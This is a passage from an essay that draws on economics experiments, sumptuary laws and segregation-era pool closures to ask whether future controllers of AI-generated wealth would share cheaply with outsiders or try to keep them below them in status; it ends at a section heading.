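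Each subject divided real money with an anonymous stranger many times. Fisman and Markovits explain in Slate (2015) that for each dollar a subject gave up, the stranger sometimes received only 10 cents and sometimes as much as $10. Varying this amount shows how much subjects favour themselves over the stranger and whether they prefer a larger total or more equal shares.

The researchers summarised each person's choices with a formula for satisfaction, a method that Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014), in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, also used. Its standard form is:

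(a × sʳ + (1 − a) × oʳ)^(1/r)

Here, s is what the subject keeps and o is what the other person gets. The weight a is 1 for a selfish person and 0.5 for a fair-minded one, who counts both people equally. The number r measures how the subject trades off efficiency (the size of the total) against equality. A fair-minded person with r close to 1 cares only about the total, while one with r far below zero cares only about whoever has less and so equalises the two amounts.

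The table shows what four kinds of people would do with $10.

| Kind of person | When $1 given brings $10 | When $1 given brings 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-minded, cares only about the total | Keeps nothing, other gets $100 | Keeps $10, other gets nothing |
| Fair-minded, cares only about equality | Both get $9.09 | Both get $0.91 |
| Selfish | Keeps $10, other gets nothing | Keeps $10, other gets nothing |
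| Wants the other person to have less | Keeps $10, other gets nothing | Keeps $10, other gets nothing |

Preferring a larger total is different from wanting others to have less. When giving is cheap, a person who cares only about the total ends up with nothing while a stranger gets $100, which nobody who cared about staying ahead would accept. But the game cannot distinguish selfish people from those who resent another person's gain. Both keep everything because giving always costs them money, and the formula does not allow a negative weight on the other person's payoff.

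According to Fisman in Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill*, more than 30 percent of the Yale students kept nearly everything in every decision, compared with about 15 percent of the broad sample. The Berkeley students were about as selfish as those at Yale. Almost 80 percent of the Yale students put efficiency before equality, compared with just under half of the broad sample. The intermediate elites favoured efficiency by about three to two. Politics does not explain the difference, since Yale students who identified as Democrats outnumbered those who identified as Republicans by more than ten to one, and Democrats in general lean towards equality.

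The selfishness result is the bigger problem for the cheap-gift argument, because these students kept their money even when each dollar they gave up would have brought someone else $10. But giving would have meant losing money they could use, whereas a controller would give up a share too small to notice.

The efficiency result could imply more giving or less, depending on what the controller wants to maximise. If she wanted to maximise well-being, she would have a strong reason to give, because the money would do far more for outsiders than for her. If she wanted to maximise wealth, she might prefer to invest the money, because investment could increase the total while an ordinary transfer would leave it unchanged.

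The finding that elites are less fair-minded may be an artefact of how the researchers ran the game. Nax and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are elites really less fair-minded?* that the elite groups played interactive versions, while the general sample played a standard dictator game, in which one person decides and the other receives. When they gave everyone the standard game, they found no significant class differences, and any differences tended to go the other way, so it would be unwise to assume that elites are twice as likely as other people to be selfish.

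### Dividing other people's earnings

The efficiency finding has better support, from an experiment in which the people dividing the money had none of their own at stake. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, tested 271 students on Cornell's MBA programme, whose alumni include chief executives and members of Congress. The researchers paired online workers who had done a five-minute encryption task and gave $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. Either a coin flip or the workers' performance decided who won. A student then chose how much of the $6 to move to the loser, knowing the researchers might carry out the choice.

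Preuss and colleagues measured the remaining inequality with the Gini coefficient, which here runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (the winner keeps everything). When a coin flip decided the winner, the MBA students left an average Gini of 0.43, compared with 0.29 across four representative American samples, equivalent to leaving the loser with $1.71 rather than $2.13. When the winner had performed better, the difference was much smaller, with Ginis of 0.61 for the MBA students and 0.57 for the American samples.

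In another version, each dollar taken from a coin-flip winner gave the loser only 50 cents. This raised the Gini coefficient of the MBA students' divisions by 0.21, while similar costs have had little or no effect on how Americans in general divide money. Cornell undergraduates studying business behaved much like the MBA students.

Only about 23 percent of the MBA students fitted the libertarian pattern of leaving inequality alone whatever its source, and about 10 percent were egalitarians. The largest group, 44 percent, fitted none of the standard patterns. Many in this group redistributed more money after a coin flip than after a performance contest, but still let a lucky winner keep some of the advantage.

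Students at elite universities may never become rich, so Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2023), in *Wealthy Americans and redistribution*, studied people who already were. Their 2019 draft, *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?*, describes a sample of 465 people from the richest 5 percent of Americans, with household incomes above $250,000 or at least $1 million in financial assets, and 417 people from the other 95 percent. These participants also divided $6 between two workers. The workers' earnings depended on luck in some pairs and on performance in others. In a mixed version, earnings depended on performance, but each worker's score had a 20 percent chance of being set to zero.

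| Source of the earnings | Average share moved to the loser: top 5% | Average share moved: other 95% | Chose equal pay: top 5% | Chose equal pay: other 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 23.8% | 26.3% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Performance and luck | 27.4% | 32.9% | 27.5% | 37.8% |

Moving 50 percent would have given both workers the same amount. The difference in average shares was not statistically significant when only performance counted. It was significant in the mixed version, where the rich moved about 33 cents less, and it was largest when luck alone decided. Fewer than 2 percent of all participants left the loser with more than the winner, which fits the reluctance to reverse ranks that Xie and colleagues found.

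The rich were also less willing to raise top income and estate taxes, and differences in how people divided the workers' pay explained up to 45 percent of that gap. But the rich did not seem less altruistic. By their own account, they were more willing to give to good causes and donated a larger share of their income. Most people in the top 5 percent are far from being billionaires, so these results may not show how billionaires give.

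These results suggest that the rich are more comfortable with inequality, but not that they would be upset to see it shrink. The people dividing the money were not in the contest, so helping the loser could not threaten their own rank. They could help the loser only by taking from the winner, whereas a cheap gift to the poor would leave everyone at the top almost as rich as before. People who think large gaps are fair may still be happy to see the poor live well.

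Not every comparison finds that the rich divide money differently from people with less. In a redistribution experiment, Brunetti, Grimalda and Marino (2025) found that high-income and low-income Americans followed much the same patterns and made quantitatively similar decisions.

### People who made their own fortunes

Among the rich Americans in Cohn and colleagues' sample, those born into wealth had fairness preferences similar to the general population's, while those who said they had climbed the income ladder were particularly accepting of inequality. In a University of Michigan account, one of the researchers says this contradicts the idea that people from humble beginnings will sympathise with a more equal distribution.

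The first controllers might well be founders rather than heirs, and a founder who believed she had risen fairly might see no injustice in outsiders having very little.

Climbing may not have changed these people's views, however. People who already accepted inequality may have been more likely to start companies or take financial risks. Participants also reported their families' earlier standing themselves, and successful people may exaggerate how far they have come. Either way, accepting unequal pay between two strangers is only weak evidence about whether someone would refuse to help outsiders when helping required almost no sacrifice.

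### Millionaires and misdelivered envelopes

In *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy asked Dutch people with at least €1 million in the bank to divide money between themselves and someone else. Unlike people who divide workers' earnings, the millionaires kept less if they gave more. On average, they gave low-income recipients more than half of the money, which was more than they gave fellow millionaires.

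A strong attachment to the gap would predict the opposite, because giving to poorer people narrows it. But the millionaires hardly needed the money and knew that researchers would see their choices. *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) avoided both problems with an experiment whose subjects did not know they were taking part.

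The researchers chose 180 rich households in a medium-sized Dutch city, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with about €27,000. An experimenter in a postal uniform put a stamped envelope addressed to a man called Joost through the wrong letterbox. The envelope was semi-transparent and showed a postcard from Joost's grandfather saying he was sending him money. It contained €5 or €20, in cash or on a bank-transfer card that only Joost could use. A household could keep the cash but gain nothing from the card. Returning a card took rich and poor households about the same time and effort.

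| What the envelope contained | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-transfer card | 85.6% | 47.8% |
| Cash | 76.7% | 27.8% |
| Both together | 81% | 38% |

Some of the difference seems to come from financial pressure rather than character. Poor households returned fewer envelopes as the weeks passed after payday, while rich households showed no such pattern. Once Andreoni and colleagues allowed for this and for the distance to the nearest postbox, the gap for transfer cards fell from 38 to 31 percentage points.

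The researchers also checked several other explanations. Of 85 letters posted directly to Joost in the same neighbourhoods, 84 arrived, so postal workers were not keeping the envelopes. A belief that Joost was better off than they were did not seem to be what held poor households back. When the postcard said he was struggling to pay his bills, they returned 53 percent of the envelopes, not significantly more than before. When the researchers promised households €20 for posting an envelope, rich households posted 69 percent, less than when the money was for Joost, while poor households posted 60 percent, more than before.

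In *The Misaddressed Letter Experiment*, Leigh and Leigh (2018) similarly found that letters were returned at higher rates in more affluent neighbourhoods. About half of all the letters came back.

For a household with €2.5 million, keeping a €20 note would have increased its wealth by 0.0008 percent, which is close to the tiny shares in the cheap-gift argument. More than three-quarters of the rich households that received cash envelopes returned the money. This suggests that most rich people will do a small favour for a stranger when it costs almost nothing and nobody seems to be watching. But the money already belonged to Joost, so returning it may reflect respect for property as much as generosity, whereas a controller making a gift would be giving away wealth that was legally hers.

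The experiment is less informative about status. Joost lived in a middle-class neighbourhood, and neither €5 nor €20 would have brought him noticeably closer to a household with €2.5 million. Someone who disliked any gain by others could have thrown the transfer card away without losing anything. At most about 14 percent of the rich households did so, and some of them may have forgotten to post it.

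### Whether wealth or power makes people crueller

The envelope results contradict earlier psychology research that linked higher class with selfish and unethical behaviour. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that higher-class people were more likely to behave unethically, but Andreoni and colleagues cite two failed replications. They argue that the evidence now suggests richer people are no less willing to help, and help more in most studies.

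Côté, House and Willer argued in 2015 that higher-income people become less generous where economic inequality is high, but an attempt to repeat the study, published in 2024, failed. It is the only attempt listed in FORRT's *High economic inequality leads higher-income individuals to be less generous*, an entry in an atlas of replications. The claim would have been especially relevant to controllers, who would live with more inequality than anyone in history.

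Power may affect people differently from wealth, since a person can have power over others without being respected by them. Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky studied this combination in *The Destructive Nature of Power Without Status* (2012). They gave students roles with high or low status and more or less control over a partner, then let them choose harmless or humiliating tasks for the partner to perform. Students with power but low status chose more demeaning tasks than the rest, including those with both power and status.

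If this result holds more widely, controllers would be most dangerous when outsiders despised them. Controllers who were denied deference might humiliate outsiders to feel important, rather than to keep them poor. Outsiders who gave controllers honours in return for gifts could then make controllers less likely to mistreat them. But this was one laboratory experiment in which students held power for a few minutes, and the failed replications of research on class are a reason for caution about similar findings.

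People who behave more kindly can still care a great deal about rank. Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Niklas Steffens reported in *The More You Have, the More You Want?* (2020) that people of higher social class had a stronger desire for wealth and status. That desire need not include a wish to hold others down.

### From small sums to unchecked power

The small size of the givers' sacrifices weakens this evidence less than the small size of the recipients' gains. A controller's sacrifice would also be tiny as a share of her wealth, but her gift could let recipients move into her neighbourhood, buy what she buys or stop working for her. A few euros or dollars did not let anyone do these things. The rich people in these experiments were generous when generosity could not affect their standing, so the results provide little evidence about those who would give only as long as outsiders stayed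 below them in status.

Being observed probably made some subjects behave better, as it did in the money-burning games. The envelope experiment suggests that rich people's good behaviour does not depend entirely on an audience. But the households in that experiment lived under laws and among neighbours, and could have worried that someone would trace the missing money, whereas controllers might have nobody to answer to.

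It is hard to predict how unchecked power would affect a person's generosity. It could remove shame and the fear of punishment, which restrain people who would enjoy keeping others down. It could also remove the fear of rivals, which seems to have caused much of the destruction in the money-burning games. A dictator game gives someone complete control over a small sum, but the recipient cannot threaten them afterwards and has no long relationship with them. Controllers, by contrast, would have to decide how to treat the same outsiders year after year, and could come to see their obedience as normal.

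The people who controlled a society's wealth would not be a random sample of the rich either. The Dutch households included anyone who lived in an expensive house, but controllers might have had to beat many ambitious rivals. If people who care unusually strongly about rank are more likely to win such contests, the average millionaire's behaviour would overstate how generous the controllers would be. However, these contests might mainly favour people who want to outrank other powerful people, and such winners could still be willing to make outsiders rich as long as their rivals paid the same share.

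## Laws that forbade commoners to dress like their superiors

For centuries, rulers in Europe and Asia had a lasting power over society that no experiment can give its subjects, and many used it to decide what people below them could wear. They did this through sumptuary laws, which restrict private spending on things such as clothes, feasts and weddings. The laws on clothing usually set a different limit for each rank.

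Laws that forbade commoners to dress like their superiors are a close historical test of whether elites resent gains by the people below them, because commoners bought the clothes with their own money. When a merchant's wife bought a silk gown, a countess kept her own gowns, land and income and lost only some of her distinction. Banning the gown also went further than refusing to give commoners a gift, since the elite had to pay officials to stop people from enjoying what they had earned.

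Clothes were an obvious mark of rank. They were often a household's largest expense after food and other necessities, according to *The Political Economy of Status Competition* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024). One preacher claimed that Florentine women might pay more than sixty florins for a pair of shoes, when a skilled worker earned about 37 florins a year. But a fashionable pair could cost as little as one to six florins.

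### England's rules, from ploughmen to dukes

In 1363, Parliament complained that people wore "outragious and excessive apparel" "against their estate and degree", and it limited what most of the population could wear. The table is based on the text published by the Ames Foundation. Prices are in shillings (s) and pence (d) for a whole cloth, the standard length that clothmakers sold. A shilling was 12 pence, and a pound was 20 shillings.

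| Rank | Dearest cloth allowed | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughmen, shepherds and people with goods worth under 40s | Only coarse wool, at 12d | Linen belts |
| Servants of lords and craftsmen | 26s 8d | No gold, silver, silk or embroidery |
| Craftsmen and yeomen | 40s | No gold, silver, silk or jewels |
| Gentlemen with land worth under £100 a year | 60s | No gold, silver, silk or fur |
| Gentlemen with land worth at least £133 a year | 66s 8d | Silk and silver allowed |
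| Poorer knights | 80s | No cloth of gold or ermine |
| Knights with land worth over £267 a year | No limit | No ermine; jewels only on the head |

The statute set no limits on what lords could wear. Rich merchants could dress above their rank, since one with goods worth £1,000 could dress like a gentleman whose land brought in £200 a year. Anyone who broke the rules forfeited the clothes.

Commoners had more to spend by then, because the Black Death of 1348–9 had killed so many workers that the survivors could demand higher wages. Measured in wheat, artisans' wages were 47 percent higher in 1360–79 than in 1300–09, and by 1440–59 they had more than doubled.

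Some of the rules also saved employers money. The statute allowed servants only one meal of meat or fish a day, and Parliament had already capped wages in 1351. Greed explains those measures at least as well as status does. It explains the limits on cloth less well, because they applied even to cloth that people bought for themselves. Still, employers may have hoped that servants in plainer clothes would ask for less pay.

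The law lasted less than two years. In 1365 the Commons, which represented the counties and towns, asked that people of every rank be free to choose their food and clothing. According to British History Online's *Edward III* (2005), the king agreed.

In 1463, at the Commons' request, Parliament passed a new act regulating dress, the first in England to last for any length of time. Anyone below the rank of lord who wore purple silk faced a £10 fine, and labourers who wore cloth costing more than two shillings a yard faced a fine of 3s 4d. Mayors of London could dress like knights, and aldermen like gentlemen with £40 a year. An act of 1483 reserved purple silk and cloth of gold for the king's close family, though dukes and lords could wear certain kinds of cloth of gold.

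Parliament regulated dress again in 1510 with an act that, according to Hooper's *The Tudor Sumptuary Laws* (1915), let anyone sue for an offender's clothes and let the king grant exemptions by licence. Elizabeth I later issued twelve edicts on dress. According to the Folger Shakespeare Library, James I's first Parliament effectively voided all the Acts of Apparel in 1604.

### How far people obeyed

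The acts of 1463 and 1483 both began with complaints that nobody was enforcing the earlier laws. Cox's *Tudor Sumptuary Laws and Academical Dress* concludes that such laws generally failed and that people could often ignore them without punishment.

There is also evidence that these laws were enforced. Desierto and Koyama report that in 1591 or 1592 a lawyer lost his office after appearing before the Privy Council in great ruffs and other clothes reserved for nobles. Elizabethan London appointed men in each ward to look for offenders, and soon needed more men to do it. A historian found only one possible violation, a silk girdle, in 160 wills left by late medieval artisans. But artisans may not have been able to afford much silk, and wills did not necessarily list every garment.

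The clearest figures come from Wildberg, a German community of about 1,300 people, where officials fined 110 people for their dress in the year from February 1713. Most had worn small items or calico, a cotton cloth. So authorities in at least some places punished people for modest luxuries that could hardly have made anyone look like a noble.

### Silk in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers from the early seventeenth century, also regulated dress. Nishimura (1980) studied laws that the shogunate and six regional domains issued between 1615 and 1866, and found that the laws served to maintain a hierarchy of samurai, peasants, artisans and merchants. Sheldon (1983), in *Merchants and Society in Tokugawa Japan*, traces the merchants' place at the bottom partly to an ancient Chinese theory that China never took very seriously in practice.

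Commoners could not wear silk, except for a lower-quality kind called tsumugi. Many townspeople got around the ban by wearing silk under rougher clothes or lining plain garments lavishly, according to Samurai Archives' *Sumptuary regulations* and its earlier account of the same rules. A merchant could then enjoy silk without displaying it, which would satisfy a samurai who wanted to be recognisable by his dress but not one who wanted to keep silk from commoners.

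In Japan, too, rulers had concerns besides status. Viewing Japanese Prints' *FAQ* describes edicts that limited spending by every class, and an edict of 1649 discouraged peasants from drinking tea or saké. Rulers lived off peasants' taxes, so they had a material reason to want peasants to be frugal.

### When a ban is worth its cost

Desierto and Koyama's model explains why elites might ban finery at some levels of income but not others. An elite and the commoners just below it each divide their income between ordinary goods and status goods, such as fine clothes. Commoners value both for their own sake. The elite values its ordinary goods and its "status distance":

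l_E − l_B

Here l_E is the elite's consumption of status goods and l_B is the commoners'. The gap between them is a version of the gap to outsiders. The elite can widen it by buying more finery or by passing a law that limits what commoners buy. Such a law has a fixed cost, plus a cost that rises with the amount of finery officials have to inspect. Commoners deciding whether to obey weigh the expected fine against the pleasure of dressing well.

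The invented numbers below show how the elite's choice can change as a society grows richer. One unit of money buys one unit of finery.

| | Poor society | Middling society | Rich society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite's money for finery and enforcement | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Commoners' finery without a law | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Distance without a law | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Cost of enforcement | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Commoners' finery with a law | 0 | 0 | 7 |
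| Distance with a law | 9 | 11 | 9 |

In a poor society, a sumptuary law would waste money because commoners cannot afford finery anyway. In a middle-income society, commoners can afford some finery but cannot afford to risk a fine, so the law works. In a rich society, most commoners break the law, and the elite does better to spend the money on its own clothes. Sumptuary laws should therefore become more common as incomes first rise, and less common as incomes rise further.

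The model also predicts that this pattern will be stronger where elites take a moderate share of total income. An elite that takes nearly everything can easily outspend commoners, so it has less need for a law. Desierto and Koyama cite the Medici, the banking family that came to dominate Florence, as an example of elites too rich to feel much threatened.

### Plagues, republics and 1,181 laws

To test the model, Desierto and Koyama collected 1,181 European sumptuary laws passed between 1100 and 1850 and compared their timing with estimates of income per person. Countries passed the most laws at intermediate incomes. At low incomes, an extra $100 of annual income per person, in 1990 dollars, was associated with about 2 to 2.5 more laws per century. The estimates of this association became smaller and less precise when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between countries, and medieval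 income figures are rough or missing for many places.

They also studied more than 300 laws from over 40 Italian cities between 1100 and 1500. Here they used plague outbreaks as a substitute for income data, because an outbreak killed workers and raised survivors' wages, and its timing was largely a matter of chance. Cities that had suffered an outbreak in the previous two decades passed more sumptuary laws. The estimated ratio was 1.2, which would normally mean about a fifth more laws for each outbreak.

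Before plague arrived in 1348, cities that later suffered many outbreaks passed sumptuary laws at much the same rate as the others. The result also held when Desierto and Koyama left out the years around the Black Death, the half-century after it, or the worst-hit cities. Because this dataset ends in 1500, they could use it to test only the rise of the laws. The evidence for the decline comes from the country comparisons, including a French series in which laws per decade rose and then fell as income grew.

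The link between plague and new laws against luxury was strong in republics and in cities with a history of self-government, and weak or absent in cities under a single ruler. The model predicts this difference if despots and their circles took a larger share of income. Plague might instead have led to these laws for another reason, such as fear of God's anger, but a general rise in piety would not obviously produce the difference. However, republics may simply have passed more laws about everything.

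Roman laws on banquets, passed between 182 and 18 BC, may offer a parallel. Dari-Mattiacci and Plisecka, in *Luxury in ancient Rome*, attribute them to a mismatch between political and economic power as Rome expanded. Elites may be most inclined to restrict luxury when they hold office but others are catching up with them in wealth. Controllers who held nearly all the power and wealth would not be in that position.

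Desierto and Koyama's data also usually show only that a city or country passed a law, not what it contained or whether it merely renewed an old one. Ten laws in a century might mean that the elite was determined to restrict luxury, or that its first nine laws failed. Any motive for restricting luxury would become more pressing once more people could afford it, so the timing of the laws cannot show by itself that the motive was status, and their wording is better evidence of motive.

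### Other reasons to regulate dress

Rulers justified most of these laws by appealing to the common good, and rarely said that they wanted to stay ahead of commoners. Nuremberg's rulers came close to saying so in an ordinance of 1657, in which they complained that the classes were "barely to be known apart".

One common justification was economic. The Commons complained in 1463 that extravagant dress was impoverishing England and enriching foreign countries. But a law to protect English weavers or keep money in the country should restrict foreign goods for everyone. Parliament had come close to that in 1337, when it banned foreign cloth for all but the royal family. The act of 1483 also banned foreign woollens, but it exempted lords, who could afford to buy the most. Protecting weavers also wouldn't explain why labourers could not buy expensive English cloth.

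Lawmakers also justified these laws on religious grounds. A 1420 ordinance in Palermo condemned everything immoderate and vain as contrary to scripture. That objection applies equally to people of every rank, yet even England's decency rule of 1463, which required jackets long enough to cover the buttocks, applied only to men below the rank of lord.

There is more evidence that the laws were meant to keep nobles from ruining themselves. In a proclamation of 1574, reprinted by Lapham's Quarterly, Elizabeth I complained of the "wasting and undoing of a great number of young gentlemen" who ran into debt over clothes. French edicts also restrained courtiers. In *The Fabric of Everyday Life*, Gillain discusses a seventeenth-century print of a courtier who has exchanged his finery for a plainer outfit and claims, not very convincingly, to approve. Laws like these could end an arms race of the kind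 Frank describes, in which each courtier spends heavily only to keep his rank among his peers. The English limits of 1363 also rose with income, as limits meant to prevent debt would. But preventing debt does not explain why only the king's family could wear purple silk in 1483, since a duke could have afforded it too.

Fines brought in some money, and the 1463 act assigned them to the king's household. But if revenue had been the main aim, Parliament would have had no reason to exempt the richest people in the country.

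Fear of rivals led to a different sort of dress law, which restrained the powerful people whom the sumptuary acts mostly left alone. In 1399, after complaints that lords' uniformed followers were interfering in lawsuits, Parliament forbade lords to give such uniforms to knights, esquires or yeomen.

The exemptions for people at the top are therefore the best evidence of a status motive, and the other motives explain some of the laws' other provisions. It is less clear whose status the laws protected. In England, the requests for such laws in 1463 and 1483 came from the Commons, whose members ranked well below the great lords and not far above prosperous tradesmen. Much of the pressure for these laws may have come from people worried about those just beneath them, as in the studies of last-place aversion. But kings also took part in making the laws, and the rules for ploughmen restricted people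 who threatened nobody's rank.

### Why the laws faded

Desierto and Koyama attribute the decline of these laws after 1600 mainly to evasion and the rising cost of enforcement. Shops began to sell ready-made clothes, and cloth became cheaper. By the eighteenth century an English working woman could buy a gown for eight shillings, perhaps a week's wages or less. In France, officials searched workshops more often, but buyers switched from forbidden luxuries to new ones that the laws didn't cover. The guilds, which had helped to police their own members, were losing control of trade. By the nineteenth century, fine clothing also mattered less as a sign of rank.

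The first English repeal had a different cause. In 1365 the people who objected to the law had seats in Parliament, and Edward III needed their help. His chancellor told the lords that royal revenues could not cover half of his expenses, and Parliament granted him a tax on wool. British History Online's editors point out that the Commons agreed to the tax before they knew how he would answer their petitions, so the repeal was not a direct exchange for the tax, but he had good reason to keep them content. Controllers whose wealth came from AI would not need outsiders' taxes or consent.

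They could also enforce a ban cheaply. Medieval officials had to inspect people in the street, and in 1427 Florence could not find enough citizens willing to serve on its enforcement board. Controllers who owned the factories could refuse to make a product for outsiders, and AI systems could monitor whatever outsiders made for themselves. In the example of the rich society, perfect enforcement at no cost would raise the elite's distance from 12 to 20, and the elite would lose its reason for abandoning the law.

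A very rich controller would have less reason to impose a ban, because someone with a million units of finery would hardly notice if outsiders went from 8 units to 16. The controller would then gain almost as little from a general ban as they would lose by imposing it, so slight goodwill might be enough to prevent one. A ban on a particular good would be more tempting, given the laboratory evidence that people value a thing more when others want it and cannot have it.

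Controllers might instead adopt new marks of rank and let outsiders have the old luxuries. Japanese fashion changed in a similar way in the 1680s, when a crackdown on showy clothes led people to prize subtler designs. But a new mark works only until outsiders copy it. Japanese officials responded to changing fashions by extending their rules from fabrics to weaves, dyed patterns and hair ornaments. Controllers who could enforce such rules without effort or expense might keep adding to them as long as outsiders kept finding new things to wear.

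## Public swimming pools closed rather than shared

In the 1950s and 1960s, when courts ruled that Black residents could swim in whites-only public pools, some American cities drained the pools, filled them in or sold them. This deprived white residents of something they enjoyed, whereas sumptuary laws took finery from commoners and left most of the elite's own wardrobes alone.

Letting more people use an existing pool costs little until it gets crowded, so closing one rather than sharing it resembles refusing to give a nearly free gift. But swimmers share water and changing rooms, while someone who gives money away never has to meet the recipient. White residents may have objected to swimming alongside Black families, or to Black families having somewhere good to swim. Only the second objection would count against the argument that people will give when giving costs them little.

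### How cities built the pools and gave them up

American towns built thousands of public pools in the 1920s and 1930s, many larger than football fields, as the historian Jeff Wiltse describes in *Swimming in the Long Shadows of Segregation*. The pool at Fairground Park in St. Louis, which opened in 1919, held up to 10,000 swimmers, according to KTVZ. Oak Park's pool in Montgomery, Alabama, could hold 1,000, according to *APHA Opening General Session* (2021), Public Health Newswire's report on a speech by the policy writer Heather McGhee.

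In National Geographic's *Public swimming pools are still haunted by segregation's legacy*, Wiltse says that earlier generations of the white elite had regarded working-class whites and Black people as equally dirty. The large new pools welcomed whites of every class, but many excluded Black swimmers. Wiltse's history of American pools, *Contested Waters* (2007), describes two common objections to racially mixed swimming. Whites believed Black people were more likely to carry disease, and they objected to Black men being near white women in bathing suits, since men and women had only recently begun to swim together.

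Some cities responded to desegregation by closing or selling their public pools. St. Louis eventually drained the Fairground Park pool and closed it for good. In another city, after a judge made clear that the city would lose its case, citizens voted 1,758 to 89 to sell all its recreational facilities. A local Lions' Club, a service club, bought the pool and ran it for whites only, according to Ebony's *Swimming Pools Have Long Been a Racial Battleground in America*. Montgomery closed its whole parks department and sold its zoo animals, according to LitCharts' study guide to McGhee's *The Sum of Us*.

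It is hard to say how many pools were lost in this way. In *The right wing is not a friend of the Jewish community*, McGhee told The Forward that the country had about 2,000 lavish public pools at mid-century and that "many towns" drained theirs. By one count, nearly half of Mississippi's public pools had closed by 1972, but some may have closed for other reasons. A closure also did not always mean that a city refused to share its pools. In 1956, Baltimore closed the only pool it had provided for Black residents, after desegregating the others.

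### Jackson's five swimming places

The best-documented closures are those in Jackson, Mississippi, because they led to a Supreme Court case, *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). The opinions (in full on Justia) describe a city of about 100,000 white and 50,000 Black residents, with four swimming places for whites and one for Black people. A swim cost 10 or 20 cents. The city boasted that these were the lowest prices in the country and said it kept them low "in order to serve as many people as possible".

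Three Black residents sued the city in 1962 over segregation in its parks, zoo and other facilities. In May a federal judge declared that they had a right to use these places without segregation. He declined to issue an injunction because he trusted the city's "outstanding, high class gentlemen" to obey the ruling without one. Nine days later, a newspaper quoted Mayor Allen Thompson as saying that "we are not going to have any intermingling" and that the city had the authority to sell or close its pools.

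On 27 May 1963, a committee of Black residents met Thompson and asked him to desegregate the parks and pools. Within three days, he announced that the pools would not open on schedule because of "some minor water difficulty". Jackson never reopened them, but it did desegregate its parks, auditoriums, golf courses and zoo after the Supreme Court refused in December to hear the plaintiffs' appeal for stronger measures.

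| Swimming place | Users before 1963 | Average yearly cost | Average yearly revenue | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield Park | White | $10,000 | $8,000 | Stayed closed, but the city kept it in repair |
| Riverside Park | White | $10,000 | $8,000 | Stayed closed, but the city kept it in repair |
| Leavell Woods | White | Unknown | Unknown | City gave up its lease, and the YMCA ran it for whites only |
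| Livingston Lake | White | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently became an ordinary lake again |
| College Park | Black | $10,000 | $2,300 | City sold it to the YMCA, which sold it to a mainly Black college |

The three pools with known accounts together lost $11,700 a year, or about 8 cents per resident. If every paying swimmer had stayed away after desegregation, the loss would have risen to $30,000, or 20 cents per resident, plus the cost of any extra policing. Jackson therefore gave up a benefit that would have been cheap to share, and it kept paying to maintain two pools that nobody could use.

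### What the judges decided

Black residents sued again in 1965 to make the city reopen the pools. Thompson and the parks director swore that integrated pools could not be run safely or economically, and neither mentioned the water problem. The trial judge accepted their reasons, an appeals court agreed by seven to six, and the Supreme Court ruled for the city by five to four.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the Constitution did not oblige a city to run swimming pools, and that Jackson had treated both races alike by closing its pools to everyone. He acknowledged some evidence that the council opposed integration on principle, but saw "substantial evidence" for its stated reasons. In his view, a court could not strike down a law solely because of its makers' motives, since motives were hard to establish and a council could pass the same law again with better reasons. Justice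 Harry Blackmun added that pools were a "nice-to-have" service that already lost money, and that the city had kept everything else open.

Justice Byron White replied that the closures expressed an official view that Black people were unfit to swim with whites. The city's predictions of violence and financial loss rested only on its officials' word. The city's own lawyer knew of no interracial violence in Jackson since 1961, when activists called Freedom Riders had come to challenge segregation on buses. Justice Thurgood Marshall also doubted the financial argument, because the city had kept its golf courses, which he thought probably lost almost as much.

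The ruling does not settle why Jackson closed its pools, because the majority thought the city's motive made no legal difference. According to Eisenberg (1986), in *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)*, decisions in 1976 and 1977 undermined the claim that motive is irrelevant. But the Supreme Court has never overturned the ruling, as the Jackson Free Press notes. Justice White has the better argument about the city's motive, because the city had accepted yearly losses until it had to admit Black swimmers.

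### Who could still swim

McGhee argues in *The Sum of Us* (2021) that racism has deprived white Americans of many public goods, and she uses the drained pool as her main example. According to AAIHS's review of the book, *Race and the Cost of Public Goods*, she claims that too many white people would rather go without such goods than share them. She attributes this preference to zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group's gain must be another's loss. The same belief appeared in the experiments by Brown and colleagues.

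Her claim fits white families who had nowhere else to swim, but some had other options. Before 1950, private pools were a sign of extraordinary wealth and club pools were rare. Over the next half-century, the number of private in-ground pools rose from about 2,500 to more than four million, according to Ebony. Cheaper construction and the growth of suburbs explain much of this rise, though desegregation also contributed. Wiltse's history describes white swimmers moving to private clubs as well.

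The historian Victoria Wolcott told the University at Buffalo (2019) that when cities filled in their pools, richer residents could build their own in the backyard. Elsewhere, pool managers set up membership clubs and charged fees to keep out people they considered "unfit". A family that had relied on a ten-cent swim could not afford a backyard pool, and perhaps could not afford the club either.

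Many of the people who lost their pools were not elites, and those with private alternatives lost least. Justice William Douglas made a similar point in his dissent, although he admitted that the court had no evidence about who bore the hardship.

An invented example shows why private alternatives matter. Suppose a white family values a summer at the public pool at 10, and a Black family does too. If the white family has nowhere else to swim, it will prefer closure to sharing only if it minds each unit of the Black family's enjoyment more than it values a unit of its own. If it has a backyard pool almost as good as the public one, it loses only 1 from closure, so it will prefer closure if it minds each unit of the Black family's enjoyment more than a tenth as much as it values its own. The weight of 0.29 from the Harvard survey would be enough for a family with a backyard pool to prefer closure,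 but far too small for a family without one.

Like the family with the backyard pool, controllers would lose almost nothing if a public good disappeared, but they would also never have to use it alongside anyone else.

The closures probably did the most lasting harm to Black families. In 2008, 58 percent of Black American children could not swim, almost twice the rate among white children, and they drowned at nearly three times the overall rate, according to WVIA's *Racial History of American Swimming Pools* (2008). Decades of exclusion from pools may have contributed as much to these figures as the closures did.

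### Why a city would rather have no pool

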